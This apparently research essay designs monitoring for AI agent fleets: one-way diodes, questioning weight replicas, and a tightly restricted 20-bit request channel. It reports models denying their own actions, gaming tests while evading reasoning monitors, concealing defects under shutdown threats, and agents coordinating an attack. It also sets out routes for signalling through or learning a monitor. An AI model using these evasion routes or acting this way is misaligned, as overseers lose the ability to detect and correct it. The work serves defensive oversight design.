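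The replica first needs the model's weights. At 2 bytes each, the weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up 810 GB and would take 1.8 hours to cross a gigabit link. The operator would have to send them again whenever the model changed. The transfer is manageable, but it creates a second copy of a valuable model that someone could steal. Facilities like those RAND describes aim to keep the weights inside, so their operators are unlikely to export them for monitoring. The replica could instead run at the same site, in a locked room that receives telemetry through a diode and has no connection back to the agents. The monitor's staff would have to go there to question it.

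The replica also needs the context exactly as the model received it, including system instructions, tool descriptions and formatting. A long transcript may not fit in the model's context, so the archive must show which parts were still in context when the agent acted. The exporter could send a 32-byte digest of the model's full input with every tool call. If the monitor rebuilds the input and gets a different digest, the replica's input doesn't match the model's. At 100 tool calls a second, the digests would add only 3.2 kB a second.

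Small differences in how a conversation is reloaded can change a model's answers. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) studied whether models can tell that someone has inserted or altered their earlier messages. In one test, the software that reloaded a conversation added hidden formatting tags to messages from GPT-5.2. Claude Opus 4.5 cited these tags when it judged who had written the messages, and removing them changed the results substantially.

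Models may also deny writing messages that they did write. Claude Opus 4.6 denied writing most of its own successful attempts at a set of programming tasks. GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to claim successful attempts than failed ones, so their answers partly reflected whether the work had gone well. If agent 612's replica denies deleting the directory, the monitor should trust the record of the tool call over the denial. An independent record from the gateway would be even better, since METR found faked tool calls in some transcripts.

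Running the replica also takes computing power. If the context is 200,000 tokens and processing costs $1 per million tokens, as assumed earlier, asking 50 questions about each of 100 daily incidents would cost at most $1,000 a day. It would cost far less if the monitor processed each context once and reused the result. The monitor also needs enough hardware to hold the 810 GB of weights while the replica answers. The replica should have no tools or network access, since it may share whatever fault made the agent dangerous.

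Li and colleagues ran the closest test of this approach. They left GPT-4.1 unchanged during the tasks, then questioned their trained version about GPT-4.1's transcripts. Detection was slightly worse than when the trained version did the task itself, and recovery of details fell more. The trained version was no longer robust to decoys, but it still did much better than the original model. A monitor with the weights could train its own replica to admit mistakes in the same way, while the deployed model kept following its system instructions.

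*VirtualCrime* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tried something similar with eight models that had played criminals in a text simulation. The researchers gave each model a log of its actions and asked three multiple-choice questions, including whether it had produced those actions. Some prompts described the events as real, and some added that the answers would help decide who was responsible.

Six of the models acknowledged the actions in 88 to 100% of runs, whatever the prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 87.5% of runs with the neutral prompt but 6.2% with the strongest prompt, which it usually refused to answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused in 91.8% of runs even with the neutral prompt, and it refused regardless of which model's log it was reading.

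Sonnet used more force or destruction than its task required in 5% of runs, the lowest rate of the eight models, and Haiku did so in 18.3%. The two models' refusals seem to have reflected how they respond to accusations more than what they had done. Tang and colleagues conclude that a model's later statements can't reliably verify its behaviour. A monitor that reworded a question and got a different answer from Sonnet might still conclude that Sonnet had something to hide. Before treating an inconsistency as suspicious, a monitor should put the same questions to replicas given ordinary, harmless work and see how often their answers change.

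### Lying and revealing suspicion

Some models lied consistently in the experiments, so operators cannot rely on a denial. They can, however, check some answers. If agent 612 claims that another copy of the directory exists, the disk records can show whether it does. That check depends more on good telemetry than on a live conversation. No record can settle which aims a model acquired in training. For those, probes and repeated prompts on a replica reveal more than a direct question, although their success varies widely between models.

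Questioning a live agent also shows it that it is under suspicion, and in a group like the one that attacked Hugging Face, that agent could warn hundreds of others. The one-way substitutes largely avoid this. Every agent gets the exporter's questions after every task, and only in a copy of its context that is then discarded. Questions to a replica never reach the watched system. The risk returns if the developer uses the answers to train future models.

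For a company that monitors its own models and can safely keep a second copy of the weights, a replica is in most respects better to question than the live agent. The live agent's main advantage is that it can look things up, such as whether a file still exists, but the monitor may be able to get that from the disk records. An outside auditor without the weights loses much more. The auditor can use the exporter's fixed questions, but for anything else has to ask the operator's staff to question a copy on site, then decide whether to trust the answers they report.

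## How a narrow, audited request channel works

A request channel is a deliberately limited return path. It carries only approved kinds of request, such as one for an hour of agent 612's tool outputs, and leaves a record of each. An auditor who phones the operator's staff and asks them to question a copy of the model is also using a return path, but the call can include any request and may leave no record. The channel's designers should assume that an attacker may control the monitor, and that the agents will learn whatever they can from the requests.

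### Misuse of a return path

A captured monitor that can send the agents free text could steer them, because a question such as "Why haven't you deleted the backups yet?" works as an instruction. If the monitor is a language model that reads what the agents write, the attacker could be an agent that writes something to persuade the monitor to send such a question. A captured monitor could also tell the exporter to collect less, or request so much material that the answers delay the ordinary telemetry.

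Requests also reveal what the monitor looks for. Suppose 100 agents each delete a different kind of directory, and the monitor requests context on seven of the deletions. Agents that can see the requests can learn which 93 kinds of directory were deleted without triggering a request.

The monitor could also relay messages between agents that the operator meant to isolate. For example, an AI monitor could pass on a phrase from agent 340's reasoning by quoting it in a question to agent 612. Even without free text, agent 340 could behave in a way that makes the monitor ask about agent 612, and agent 612 could take the request as a signal. The agents in the Hugging Face incident had to find their own message board, and a monitor that relays messages could serve as another.

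Agents are most likely to learn the monitor's criteria if its judgements are used in training. The Singapore Consensus warns of this danger, and Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) demonstrated it in *Monitorability Is Trainable*. They trained a small Qwen model to write programs that passed the tests it could see while evading a monitor that read its reasoning. In the version they selected for study, 86.3% of the programs gamed the tests, and the monitor caught only 1.4% of those.

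The researchers then retrained the model without using any monitor's verdicts. They gave a high reward when a program was much more probable after the reasoning the model had written for it than after other reasoning the model had written for the same task. This favoured reasoning that reveals what the model will do. They also added a constraint that discouraged the model from giving old reasoning new, private meanings. The share of programs that gamed the tests fell to 26.6%, and the monitor caught 37.4% of those programs and raised false alarms on 3.9% of the rest. Without the constraint, it caught 54.5%, but false alarms rose to 20.1%. Anwar and colleagues note that training without the monitor's feedback avoids giving the model a particular monitor to evade.

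A request channel reveals far less than a reward after every attempt, so this is only indirect evidence about requests. Another of their experiments gives more direct evidence. Following an earlier study's recipe, they trained GPT-OSS-120B on invented documents that taught it to conceal product defects, then described a monitor and the threat of shutdown if the monitor detected concealment. The documents contained no examples of disguised reasoning. The model then denied defects in 55.6% of the cases where there was one, and the monitor caught 39.5% of those denials. Retraining without monitor feedback reduced the denials to 24.5% and raised the monitor's catch rate to 93.1%.

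These figures don't isolate the effect of describing the monitor, because the documents had also taught the model to conceal. Still, the experiment suggests that a model can learn to hide from a monitor by reading about it. A few years of requests, with the reason for each, would describe the monitor in detail, so the developer should keep them out of training data.

### From the menu to the log

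The basic design has existed in industry for years. *One-Way Transfer Device with Secure Reverse Channel* (Lee, Dunn and colleagues, 2021), a patent application from the diode maker Fend, describes a diode with an additional one-way channel pointing inward. The protected side stores a list of commands in memory that nobody can rewrite without physical access. A user outside can request a command on the list, and the device rejects anything else. A monitor for AI agents could use the same idea with a list of eight requests.

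| Code | Request | Names an agent | Names an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing this time | No | No |
| 1 | Re-send all agents' text and tool calls | No | Yes |
| 2 | Send one agent's instructions, tool outputs and files | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Send a list of the files on one agent's disk | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Stop the exporter from overwriting one agent's buffer | Yes | No |
| 5 | Send full detail on one agent for the next two hours | Yes | No |
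| 6 | Put the stored questions to a copy of one agent's context | Yes | Yes |
| 7 | Report the version and digest of this menu | No | No |

Nothing on this menu reduces what the exporter collects. A captured monitor could waste effort with it but couldn't switch off the evidence.

Suppose agent 612 deletes a directory at 13:20, and the monitor decides at 13:40 that it needs the agent's instructions and files. The channel sends one message every hour, on the hour. An approver looks at the request at 14:05, so it has to wait for the 15:00 slot. The menu counts hours back from the slot, with 14:00 to 15:00 as hour 0 and 13:00 to 14:00 as hour 1. The request is therefore code 2, agent 612, hour 1, which in binary is

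010 1001100100 0000001.

Every message consists of only these 20 bits, with no field for a reason, a comment or any other free text. The reason stays in the monitor's own records.

The approver should read the request on a device that the monitor can't alter. Otherwise a captured monitor could display a request about agent 612 and obtain approval for a different request. The message is 340,481 when written as an ordinary number, and no message can exceed 1,048,575, so the approver can type it in by hand. The device translates the number back into words and, if the approver agrees, adds a tag computed from the message, the slot and a secret key. The slot matters because "hour 1" would mean a different hour if the message went out late, and because including it prevents anyone from replaying an old approval. Lee and colleagues suggest a similar precaution, in which the diode waits for confirmation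 from a system separate from the one that receives the data.

The message and tag then go to a guard, a device that passes only messages that meet fixed rules. It verifies the tag, confirms that the code, agent and hour form a valid combination, and checks that the monitor hasn't exceeded its quota for that kind of request. If any check fails, the guard sends code 0 instead, so a rejection looks the same on the link as an hour without a request.

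The guard should pass on the 20-bit request but not the tag. A typical tag is 256 bits, nearly 13 times the size of the request, and if the guard forwarded tags without verifying them, an attacker could use all of those bits to send other data. In one version of Lee and colleagues' design, only a command's number or its location in memory crosses to the protected side. Electronics convert it to a varying current and back, so no packet from outside arrives in its original form.

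The guard sends the message through a second diode, which points inward and shares no fibre with the telemetry link. Lee and colleagues would allow the two channels to share connectors but note that separate ones are more secure. Together, the two one-way links form a two-way connection, which could carry the same attacks as an ordinary cable if messages were unrestricted. The message format and the guard protect against those attacks. The second diode is there to stop telemetry from leaking back to the guard and to prevent a fault in the guard from opening the main link.

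At the far end, a small program called the handler looks up code 2 and copies the material from the exporter's store. The handler must be isolated from the agents: it shouldn't write to their context, disks or tools, and they shouldn't be able to read its memory. If code 5 made the exporter do extra work during agent 612's tool calls, the agent might notice the slowdown. The exporter can avoid this by recording full detail locally for every agent, so that a request changes only what the exporter sends. For the same reason, the stored questions should run on spare hardware. To answer requests going back 128 hours, the store would need about 22 TB for text, tool outputs, files and disk changes.

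The handler can also limit what a valid request does. In Lee and colleagues' example of a freezer thermostat, the device accepts a change from −14°C to −1°C but rejects one to 25°C. Here, the handler could cap each answer's size and refuse to collect full detail on more than 20 agents at once.

The answer returns over the normal telemetry link, labelled with the 15:00 slot. An hour of one agent's text, outputs and files is about 68 MB. If the exporter sends text at a constant rate of 1 MB a second and 80% of that is usually padding, the answer can replace the padding and arrive in about a minute and a half. Nobody watching the encrypted link would see any change. The handler also confirms each message it receives, including code 0. If the confirmation doesn't arrive, the monitor's staff know that the inward link or the handler has failed.

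Finally, each part keeps a log on storage that allows writing but not erasing. The monitor's log holds the reason and the approver's name, the guard's holds what it passed or rejected, and the handler's holds what it received and sent. A captured monitor could falsify its own log, but that log would then disagree with the others. A year has only 8,760 slots, so an auditor who spent ten seconds on each could check them all in about 24 hours of reading.

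An auditor could also run a clean copy of the monitor on the archived telemetry and check whether it makes similar requests. A language model's output varies from run to run, so one request that the clean copy didn't make would prove little, but hundreds would need an explanation.

Code 7 lets the monitor check whether anyone has altered the menu. Lee and colleagues have the device return a digest of its stored commands, which changes if the commands do. This catches an intruder who has changed only the memory. One who controls the whole handler can keep returning the old digest, so someone should still inspect the handler in person now and then.

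### How much the channel can carry

The capacity of one message is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different messages. Eight request types, 1,024 agent numbers and 128 hours give

log₂(8 × 1,024 × 128) = 3 + 10 + 7 = 20 bits.

One 20-bit message an hour comes to 480 bits a day, or about 0.006 bits a second. The true figure is a little lower because there are only 1,000 agents and the guard accepts only zeros wherever the menu doesn't call for an agent or an hour. That leaves 386,130 valid messages, or 18.6 bits each.

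A free-text question carries far more. If it has 500 tokens and the sender can choose each from a vocabulary of 100,000, it can carry

500 × log₂(100,000) ≈ 8,300 bits.

A guard that required ordinary English would reduce this, but it would have to judge meaning as well as format, and an attacker could try to fool it. Sending 8,300 bits through the menu would take more than 17 days and leave about 415 strange requests in the log. Choosing one question from a stored bank of 12, the size of Bot-Mod's, would add less than 4 bits to a message.

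These calculations count only the contents of messages, but their timing can also carry information. If the monitor could send its hourly message at any time within the hour, a program on the watched system's side could record the arrival to the nearest millisecond. An hour contains 3.6 million milliseconds, so the timing could carry up to 21.8 bits, more than the message itself. Fixed slots remove this timing information because the guard sends by its own clock. The guard also has to send something in every slot, which is why code 0 exists. If it sent nothing when there was no request, the missing message would also carry information.

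With hourly slots, a request that is ready at a random moment waits 30 minutes on average, which may be too long during an attack. The guard could instead send a message every minute but allow only 24 real requests a day, with code 0 in the other slots. This would cut the average wait to 30 seconds, but the monitor's choice of which 24 minutes to use would carry about 170 bits a day, on top of the 480 in the messages. That seems a reasonable trade where minutes matter, although a cluster of requests would now show anyone who could read the inward link that the monitor had detected something suspicious.

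### A yardstick from the 1980s

The US Defense Department set figures for acceptable leaks in the Orange Book, its criteria for evaluating secure computers. The chapter *A Guideline on Covert Channels* defines a covert channel as one a program can exploit to transfer information against the system's security policy. It covers programs that signal through stored data or by changing how quickly the system responds. The table shows how often a 20-bit message would have to go out to reach each of the guideline's limits.

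| Rate | Guidance | Equivalent for 20-bit messages |
|---|---|---|
| Over 100 bits a second | High | More than five a second |
| Under 1 bit a second | Acceptable in most uses | Fewer than one every 20 seconds |
| Over 0.1 bits a second | Provide auditing where possible | More than one every 200 seconds |

The hourly channel is about 18 times slower than the lowest of these. The reasons for the limits were practical. Many terminals ran at about 100 bits a second, and it seemed wrong to call a computer secure if secrets could leak as fast as a common device printed text. Slower channels were often built deep into a system, and closing them could slow the system for everyone. Auditing added little burden and gave administrators a chance to detect a serious leak.

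So the limits are a rough guide to what engineers once tolerated. Nobody derived them from the harm that a given number of bits could do. They also concern secrets leaking out of shared computers, while a request channel has to stop commands from getting in. A rate of 0.006 bits a second therefore doesn't prove that a channel is safe.

In *Covert Channels*, Moskowitz and Kang argue that capacity is not enough to judge a covert channel's danger, and propose a "small message criterion" as a further measure. *Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels* makes a related distinction between systems whose security fails once a small, fixed amount of information gets through and systems that fail only when information flows fast enough for long enough.

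The hourly menu protects well against attacks that need a lot of data, since a 100 kB program would take more than four and a half years to send. But if an attacker had already hidden encrypted instructions on the watched system's side, sending the 256-bit key to unlock them would take only 13 hours. A single message could give the signal to start, or select one of several hundred thousand plans prepared in advance. All of these attacks need an accomplice who can read the messages, so keeping the handler out of the agents' reach does more to prevent them than reducing the message from 20 bits to 15.

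Ordinary requests can also do harm without hidden code. If agent 612 learns that the monitor has requested its files, it has learned the most useful thing it could learn from the channel, whether the message was 20 bits or 8,000. Designers should therefore consider what would happen if an attacker sent each request on the menu at the worst possible moment.

Decoy requests can hide which agents the monitor suspects. If the monitor makes two real requests a day and fills the other 22 slots with random ones, a request that an agent detects about itself has only a one-in-12 chance of being real. Answering all 24 would take at most about 1.6 GB a day if each asked for an hour of one agent's material. But decoys make the log much harder to audit, because a captured monitor could pass off coded messages as random choices. An auditor could prevent this by generating a list of the year's decoys beforehand,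 keeping a sealed copy, and checking that every request in the log was either on the list or had a good reason.

### Existing designs

*A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication* (Kang and Moskowitz, 1993) describes the Naval Research Laboratory's Pump, which returns only acknowledgements, much less than a menu of requests would allow. The Pump sits between a less secret network and a more secret one. It stores data on its way to the more secret network and acknowledges each message it accepts, so the sender can re-send anything lost before it reached the Pump.

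A captured monitor could send information through the timing of its acknowledgements, even though they have no content it could abuse. In the 1,000-agent example, the exporter sends about 143 packets a second. If the monitor acknowledged each one directly, with a short delay to signal a one and no delay to signal a zero, it could send up to 143 bits a second, which the Orange Book would have called high. The Pump prevents this by sending its own acknowledgements. According to *Transferring data into a partially isolated system* (Pukšta, 2025), it bases their timing on the receiver's average response time and adds a random delay, so the receiver can influence only the average.

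If the Pump averaged the last 1,000 responses, a captured monitor would need about seven seconds to shift the average completely. A crude estimate of the leak is therefore one bit every seven seconds, or 0.14 bits a second. A cleverer code might leak faster, though the random delays would make any code less reliable. *Characterizing the Efficacy of the NRL Network Pump* analyses how the buffer and added noise affect this kind of signalling. Even at the crude rate, the Pump would leak about 25 times as fast as the hourly menu, because it has to answer every packet.

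Lee and colleagues' diode is the closest existing design to the menu. They claim that it prevents anyone from sending malware or unauthorised commands, since arbitrary files cannot cross it. The claim holds for malware if the list contains only simple commands, but some versions would also pass specific files chosen in advance. The claim is too strong for commands, because without the optional confirmation step, someone who controls the outside computer can send any command on the list at any time. The application also describes a version that uses firmware instead of physical isolation, though Lee and colleagues prefer physical isolation. It reports no tests of how well any version resists attack.

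Pukšta's own protocol, UCFTP, shows how much a one-way link can carry if nobody restricts the messages. It is meant for researchers studying malware on an isolated machine who need to send in files and commands while blocking all outgoing data. The commands include running a program, passing instructions to the command line and deleting files. The sender proves its identity cryptographically, encrypts the data and adds RaptorQ repair packets, and the receiver rejects replayed messages.

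This is sensible for malware research, because the dangerous machine is inside and the researcher outside is trustworthy. A monitor's return path, however, has to work even if the sender has been captured, and a captured monitor would pass UCFTP's identity check. The protections against forgery and replay are still worth copying for the link between the approver and the guard. RaptorQ is unnecessary for a 20-bit message, which the guard can send ten times instead. UCFTP also assumes that the link's speed and losses are known and that no attacker floods the link. Pukšta warns that the prototype may crash.

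An operator could also leave the monitor disconnected except for ten minutes a day, when staff plug in an ordinary two-way cable. The monitor could then request lost records, change settings and send queries. The cable would be connected less than 1% of the time, but a compromised monitor could wait for it. In ten minutes a gigabit link can carry 75 GB, more than a billion times as much as the menu carries in a day. A short connection mainly helps when attackers need to work interactively for hours or when staff watch everything that crosses.

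A human courier, unlike a cable, can refuse a request that makes no sense. How much the courier can carry depends on what the operator allows. A memory stick can carry as much as the cable, while a card with a seven-digit number holds about 23 bits, only slightly more than a menu request. People can also carry signals without knowing it. Pukšta describes this problem in the Starlight Interactive Link, a device that lets one person use computers on a secret and an ordinary network from the same desk. Malicious software on the secret side could reorder menu items so that the user moves the mouse in a predictable way, and the ordinary computer would receive those movements. The device's designers accepted the risk because both computers would have to be compromised and the user would probably notice.

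An approver or courier is in a similar position, because the monitor chooses which requests they receive. The approver can reject a request for agent 612's files if nothing in the records justifies it. But if a captured monitor has good reasons to ask about either agent 612 or agent 340, its choice between them can get one bit past any approver.

The designs differ in which of the four lost functions they restore.

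| Design | Re-sending lost data | Context | Questions to the model | Changes to collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRL Pump | Automatic, up to the Pump | No | No | No |
| Hourly menu, or diode with stored commands | An hour at a time | The kinds on the menu | Stored questions only | Stored settings only |
| UCFTP | Anything | Anything | Anything | Anything |
| Ten-minute daily connection | Once a day | Once a day | Once a day | Once a day |
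| Human courier | After long outages | Within hours or days | On site | Within hours or days |

Each re-send request on the menu covers a whole hour because naming one packet would take more bits. The agents' text fills about 12 million packets a day, so a packet number would need 24 bits, more than the entire request message. An hour of all the agents' text is only 720 MB, which a gigabit link can carry in about six seconds, so re-sending more than was lost takes little time. The Pump is better for constant small losses, but error correction already fixes most of those without a return path.

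Requests for context fit the menu best. The monitor needs to name only an agent and an hour, and the answer can be millions of times larger than the request. Requests to change what is collected fit if the designers stored the right setting beforehand. If staff discovered that the exporter had never recorded overwritten files, the menu wouldn't help, because they would still need a release to start recording them.

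Questions fit the channel worst of all the request types, because code 6 can run only stored questions and a useful follow-up often depends on the last answer. Free text would allow follow-ups, but it would also let a captured monitor write instructions to a model. An operator who needs open-ended questioning would do better to use a replica than to allow free text on the channel.

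## When better coverage justifies a request channel

Even a 20-bit menu gives an attacker something to work with, so an operator should add one only if the monitor would catch enough extra harm to make up for the risk. A channel is justified when

*N*(*d*₁ − *d*₀)*L* > *rC* + *K*.

*N* is the number of incidents a year. The monitor detects a share *d*₀ of them without the channel and *d*₁ with it. *L* is the loss avoided per detection, *r* is the yearly chance that someone compromises the channel, *C* is the resulting loss, and *K* is the yearly running cost.

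### A worked case

Suppose the 1,000 agents cause ten serious incidents a year. The monitor detects seven of them without a channel and would detect eight with one. Each detection avoids a loss of 1 unit, say $1 million, and a compromise would cost 100 units. If the channel costs nothing to run, the left side is

10 × 0.1 × 1 = 1,

and the right side is 100*r*. The two are equal when *r* is 1% a year, so the channel is worth having if the operator expects less than one compromise a century.

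Running costs lower the break-even *r*. Keeping an approver on duty day and night takes about five full-time staff, and if they cost $500,000 a year, the break-even *r* falls to 0.5%. If *K* is more than 1 unit, no channel is safe enough to be worthwhile. Late detections also lower the break-even *r*. If half of the extra detections come after the files are permanently lost, the benefit halves.

Averages can hide the incidents that matter most. An incident that happens once in 50 years and costs 500 units adds 0.02 × 0.1 × 500 = 1 to the left side if the channel improves its detection by the same ten percentage points, which is as much as the ten ordinary incidents combined. An operator who includes catastrophes in *C* should also include them in *L*.

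### The right baseline

The detection rate *d*₀ must be measured with the best one-way substitutes in place, such as a full archive, error correction and a replica. Comparing the request channel with a bare one-way link would credit the channel with improvements that don't need a return path. The table adds up the yearly losses from missed incidents, a running cost of 0.4 units for the substitutes, and the risk of compromise.

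| Arrangement | Share detected | Yearly cost if *r* is 0.5% | Yearly cost if *r* is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare one-way link | 50% | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Best one-way substitutes | 70% | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Substitutes and a request channel | 80% | 2.9 | 4.4 |

At 2%, a manager who compared the last row with the first would conclude that the channel saves 0.6 units a year, but the substitutes alone would save 1.6. If the monitor's staff can already phone someone for records, *d*₀ should include whatever those calls achieve.

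### A compromise that blinds the monitor

*C* is too low if an attacker could also use the channel to stop the monitor from detecting anything. If that lasted a year, the monitor would miss the eight incidents it would have caught, which adds 8 units to the loss and barely changes the answer. But unmonitored agents might cause more incidents, and the compromise itself would probably do more damage if it went unnoticed.

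| Effect of the compromise | Total loss | Break-even *r* |
|---|---|---|
| Damage of 100 units | 100 | 1% |
| The same damage, and a year of blindness | 108 | 0.93% |
| The same, but incidents rise from 10 to 100 a year | 198 | 0.51% |
| Blindness with 10 incidents, but five times the damage | 508 | 0.20% |

Some of this loss shouldn't be counted against the request channel. An attacker who captures the monitor can misreport what it reads even behind a diode, so that loss occurs with or without the channel. The channel adds to the loss if it lets the attacker cut off telemetry at the source, because a second monitor and any later investigators would then lose the records too. A menu that excludes requests to reduce collection avoids most of this added loss.

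Detection can also decline without a compromise. Suppose traces of the requests reach the developer's training data and make each year's models five percentage points harder to catch. The channel's gain would be ten points in the first year, five in the second and nothing in the third. From the fourth year, the monitor would do worse than without the channel.

### When nobody knows *r*

An operator can't look up *r*, because request channels for AI monitors exist mostly as proposals. After *n* years of operation without a compromise, the operator can be 95% confident that *r* is below about 3/*n*, so showing that *r* is below 1% would take 300 years. A hundred similar channels could supply that much experience in three years, if their operators would notice a compromise and attackers weren't getting better. If *C* were 10,000 units, the break-even *r* would be 0.01%, and even a hundred channels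 would need 300 years.

Breaking the attack into steps gives a better estimate than guessing the overall probability. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that someone captures the monitor, a 20% chance that they then get a harmful request past the approver and the guard, and a 20% chance that the request does serious damage. The yearly chance of serious damage is then 0.4%, which is low enough to justify the channel in the worked case. But if the guard and the handler share a flaw, so that an attacker who gets past one always succeeds at the other, the chance rises to 2%.

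The operator also has to use the average of the plausible values, not the likeliest one. Suppose *r* is probably 0.1%, but there is a one-in-five chance of an undiscovered flaw that makes it 5%. The average is

0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.08%,

which is just above break-even, even though the channel is probably safe. Testing is valuable in this situation. If an attack exercise could reveal which value was right, the operator would install the channel four times in five and gain 0.9 units a year each time, so the information would be worth up to 0.72 units a year. Real exercises are less conclusive than that, but waiting a year for the results costs at most 1 unit in missed incidents.

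### The test for each lost function

The gains in this table are guesses for the hourly menu. The break-even figures are based on the worked case, as if each function had to justify the channel by itself.

| Lost function | Best one-way substitute | Extra incidents detected | Break-even *r* | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-sending lost data | Duplicate sending and an hourly carousel | 0.1% | 0.01% | Incidents that fell in gaps no copy could fill |
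| Context, with a full archive | The archive | 1% | 0.1% | Verdicts before and after each request |
| Context, with only summaries | Triggers and summaries | 10% | 1% | The same, using planted incidents |
| Changes to collection | Generous defaults and releases | 1% | 0.1% | How often staff urgently needed a setting that the menu offers |
| Questions to the model | A replica, or fixed questions after every task | 0–1% | At most 0.1% | Planted aims, tested with full telemetry on both sides |

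Retrieving context is the only function likely to justify a request channel by itself, and only when the exporter can't send everything. This could happen if disk contents are too large for the link, or if privacy rules keep users' files on the watched system's side until someone gives a reason to see them. Changing what is collected and asking questions are less likely to justify a channel, because the menu is limited to what somebody stored beforehand. The measured gains from questioning also come mostly from comparisons with monitors that received less than full telemetry.

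Investigators can measure these gains before anyone builds a channel. For each planted incident, they could record a verdict from the archive alone, then request more material from the operator's staff on paper and record a second verdict. If requests turn 10% of incidents from misses into detections, and never do the reverse, about 80 incidents would give a four-in-five chance of a statistically significant result. Comparing separate groups of incidents, with and without requests, would take about 290 in each. With only ten real incidents a year, either test has to rely on planted ones, but real agents may hide things that the testers didn't think of.

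The Hugging Face investigation is stronger evidence for keeping an archive than for adding a request channel, because a complete archive would have contained the transcripts that METR's investigators had to request.

### The case for strict isolation

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has had a similar argument about the computers that shut down a reactor in an emergency. The NRC's independent Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards recommended in a 2021 letter, *Uni-Directional Communications (Not Implemented in Software)*, that highly safety-significant systems be connected to less important ones only by one-way hardware. It reasoned that two-way links configured in software expose a plant's controls to anyone who can reach them from the internet. It cited, among other examples, a widely used firewall that turned out to contain a backdoor.

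Isolation is easy to verify, because an inspector can trace a fibre and see that the far end has no transmitter. To verify a request channel, someone has to check the guard, the approval device, the handler, the keys and three sets of logs, then check them again after every update. The advisers also wanted the decision made at the design stage, since adding one-way hardware to a finished design could require a slow and expensive licence amendment. An AI operator also has reason to start with isolation, because staff who have come to rely on a channel will resist losing it.

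The advisers also dismissed security software as a remedy because it protects only against attacks that someone has already observed. That criticism is fair for virus scanners, but it doesn't apply to a guard that accepts only a fixed list of messages. Such a guard can still contain a flaw, however.

Isolation is also harder to weaken gradually than a list of permitted requests. A new manager can understand and enforce a rule that no fibre points inward, but a list of eight requests is easy to extend. Suppose staff propose ten additions over several years. Measured against the original baseline, each would catch an extra 1% of incidents, worth 0.1 units, and add 0.09 units of expected loss from compromise, so each passes the test. But if they catch largely the same incidents, all ten together might be worth only 0.5 units and add 0.9 units of expected loss. Reviewers would miss this if they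 assessed each addition separately against that baseline, so they need to compare the whole channel with the best one-way arrangement.

This has happened on a small scale in the NRC's own documents. A 2019 draft for its reviewers mentioned one-way links, but later versions didn't, and the advisers took this as the loss of an important safeguard. An NRC review team found that the passage was only ever an example and had probably disappeared in an administrative edit (Sampson, 2021, *Concerns Pertaining to Uni-Directional Communications (Not Implemented in Software)*).

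A rule on software instructions also became looser. The NRC's *Highly-Integrated Control Rooms—Communications Issues (HICRc)* (2009) called for designs that rule out sending any software instructions to a safety processor while it is in service. The NRC's *Staff Response to ACRS Letter, Dated December 21, 2022* (2023) has newer wording that covers only instructions that "could adversely impact the processor's functionality". Staff described the revision as a clarification, and it may make little difference in practice, but somebody now has to judge which instructions could be harmful.

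### The case for limited exceptions

In the worked case with an *r* of 0.1%, refusing a request channel avoids an expected loss of 0.1 units a year from compromise but accepts a loss of 1 unit a year from missed incidents. An operator who counts only breaches will always favour isolation, because that count leaves out missed incidents. If agent 612 destroys a customer's only copy of its records and the monitor could have caught it by requesting one file, the customer has suffered a security failure even though nobody breached the boundary.

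Sampson makes a related argument against a universal rule. Every operating US reactor had already committed to one-way hardware between its protected networks and outside ones, where it had proved effective. But the review team thought the hardware might not suit new reactors that run remotely or autonomously, and that a mandate could lead to exemptions later. It concluded that requiring the hardware would not increase protection. A requirement would indeed add little at the outer boundary of existing plants, since they all had the hardware. The conclusion is less convincing for future designs and for links between systems inside a plant, which were the advisers' main concern.

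Forbidding a request channel may also lead staff to make requests in less visible ways. If they can't send a logged 20-bit message, they may phone a colleague or bring in a laptop. The strength of this argument depends on the evidence that they do so. An operator could check by recording such requests for a few months, and might find that better defaults would remove the need for most of them.

The best argument against exceptions is that the company running the agents benefits from catching its own incidents, while a compromised channel could harm people outside the company. If the company estimates *C* itself, it is likely to leave out part of their loss. Missed harm also supports an exception only for incidents that the channel would have caught and the best one-way monitor would have missed, and there may be few of these.

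On balance, isolation is a better default, and anyone who wants an exception should have to justify it. The NRC ended up close to this position. In its 2023 reply to the advisers, it added one-way hardware to a draft guide as one acceptable approach, without requiring it. Sampson's team had recommended letting reviewers narrow part of their safety review for one-way designs but not for two-way ones. Designers can still choose a two-way link, but getting it approved takes more work.

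### What nuclear guidance lets in

The NRC's 2009 guidance allows two-way links between safety equipment and the rest of a plant if they can't harm the safety equipment. The NRC later incorporated this guidance into a permanent guide, *Criteria for Programmable Digital Devices in Safety-Related Systems of Nuclear Power Plants* (2023), but the 2009 text describes the conditions in useful detail. Most of these conditions have a counterpart in the request channel.

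| Condition in the 2009 guidance | Counterpart for a request channel |
|---|---|
| Safety equipment works without any outside information | Telemetry and emergency shutdown continue if the channel fails |
| The receiving side protects itself, whatever goes wrong outside | The handler enforces its own limits and doesn't rely on the guard |
| A separate processor handles communication | The handler runs on different hardware from the exporter |
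| Messages have a fixed format and go out at regular intervals, even when nothing has changed | Every slot carries a 20-bit message, including code 0 |
| Outside stations can't suppress a safety function | No request reduces what the exporter collects |
| Physical disconnection or hardwired logic, not software, prevents changes to a running system | A key switch physically breaks the inward link |

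The menu doesn't meet every condition. Under the guidance, a message must not make a safety processor run a different part of its program, but code 5 makes the exporter start sending extra detail. The guidance also says that a safety system shouldn't receive any message unless it supports or enhances the safety function, because extra functions add complexity and therefore more errors. Its example is comparing readings from different sensors, which is useful but belongs outside the safety system. By the same reasoning, the monitor's side should analyze the agents' records, and the handler should only fetch them.

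Under another part of the guidance, designers of devices that choose between conflicting commands to a valve or pump should test every possible combination of inputs, and also every sequence if the device's response depends on earlier inputs. The menu is small enough for the simpler test, since all 1,048,576 possible messages would take 17 minutes at 1,000 a second. A free-text channel would allow far too many messages for even that test. Testing every sequence of two menu messages would take 35 years. The guard's quotas and the handler's cap of 20 agents both depend on earlier messages, so designers should keep these rules few and simple. Where a complete test is impractical, the applicant should identify what the tests leave out and justify it.

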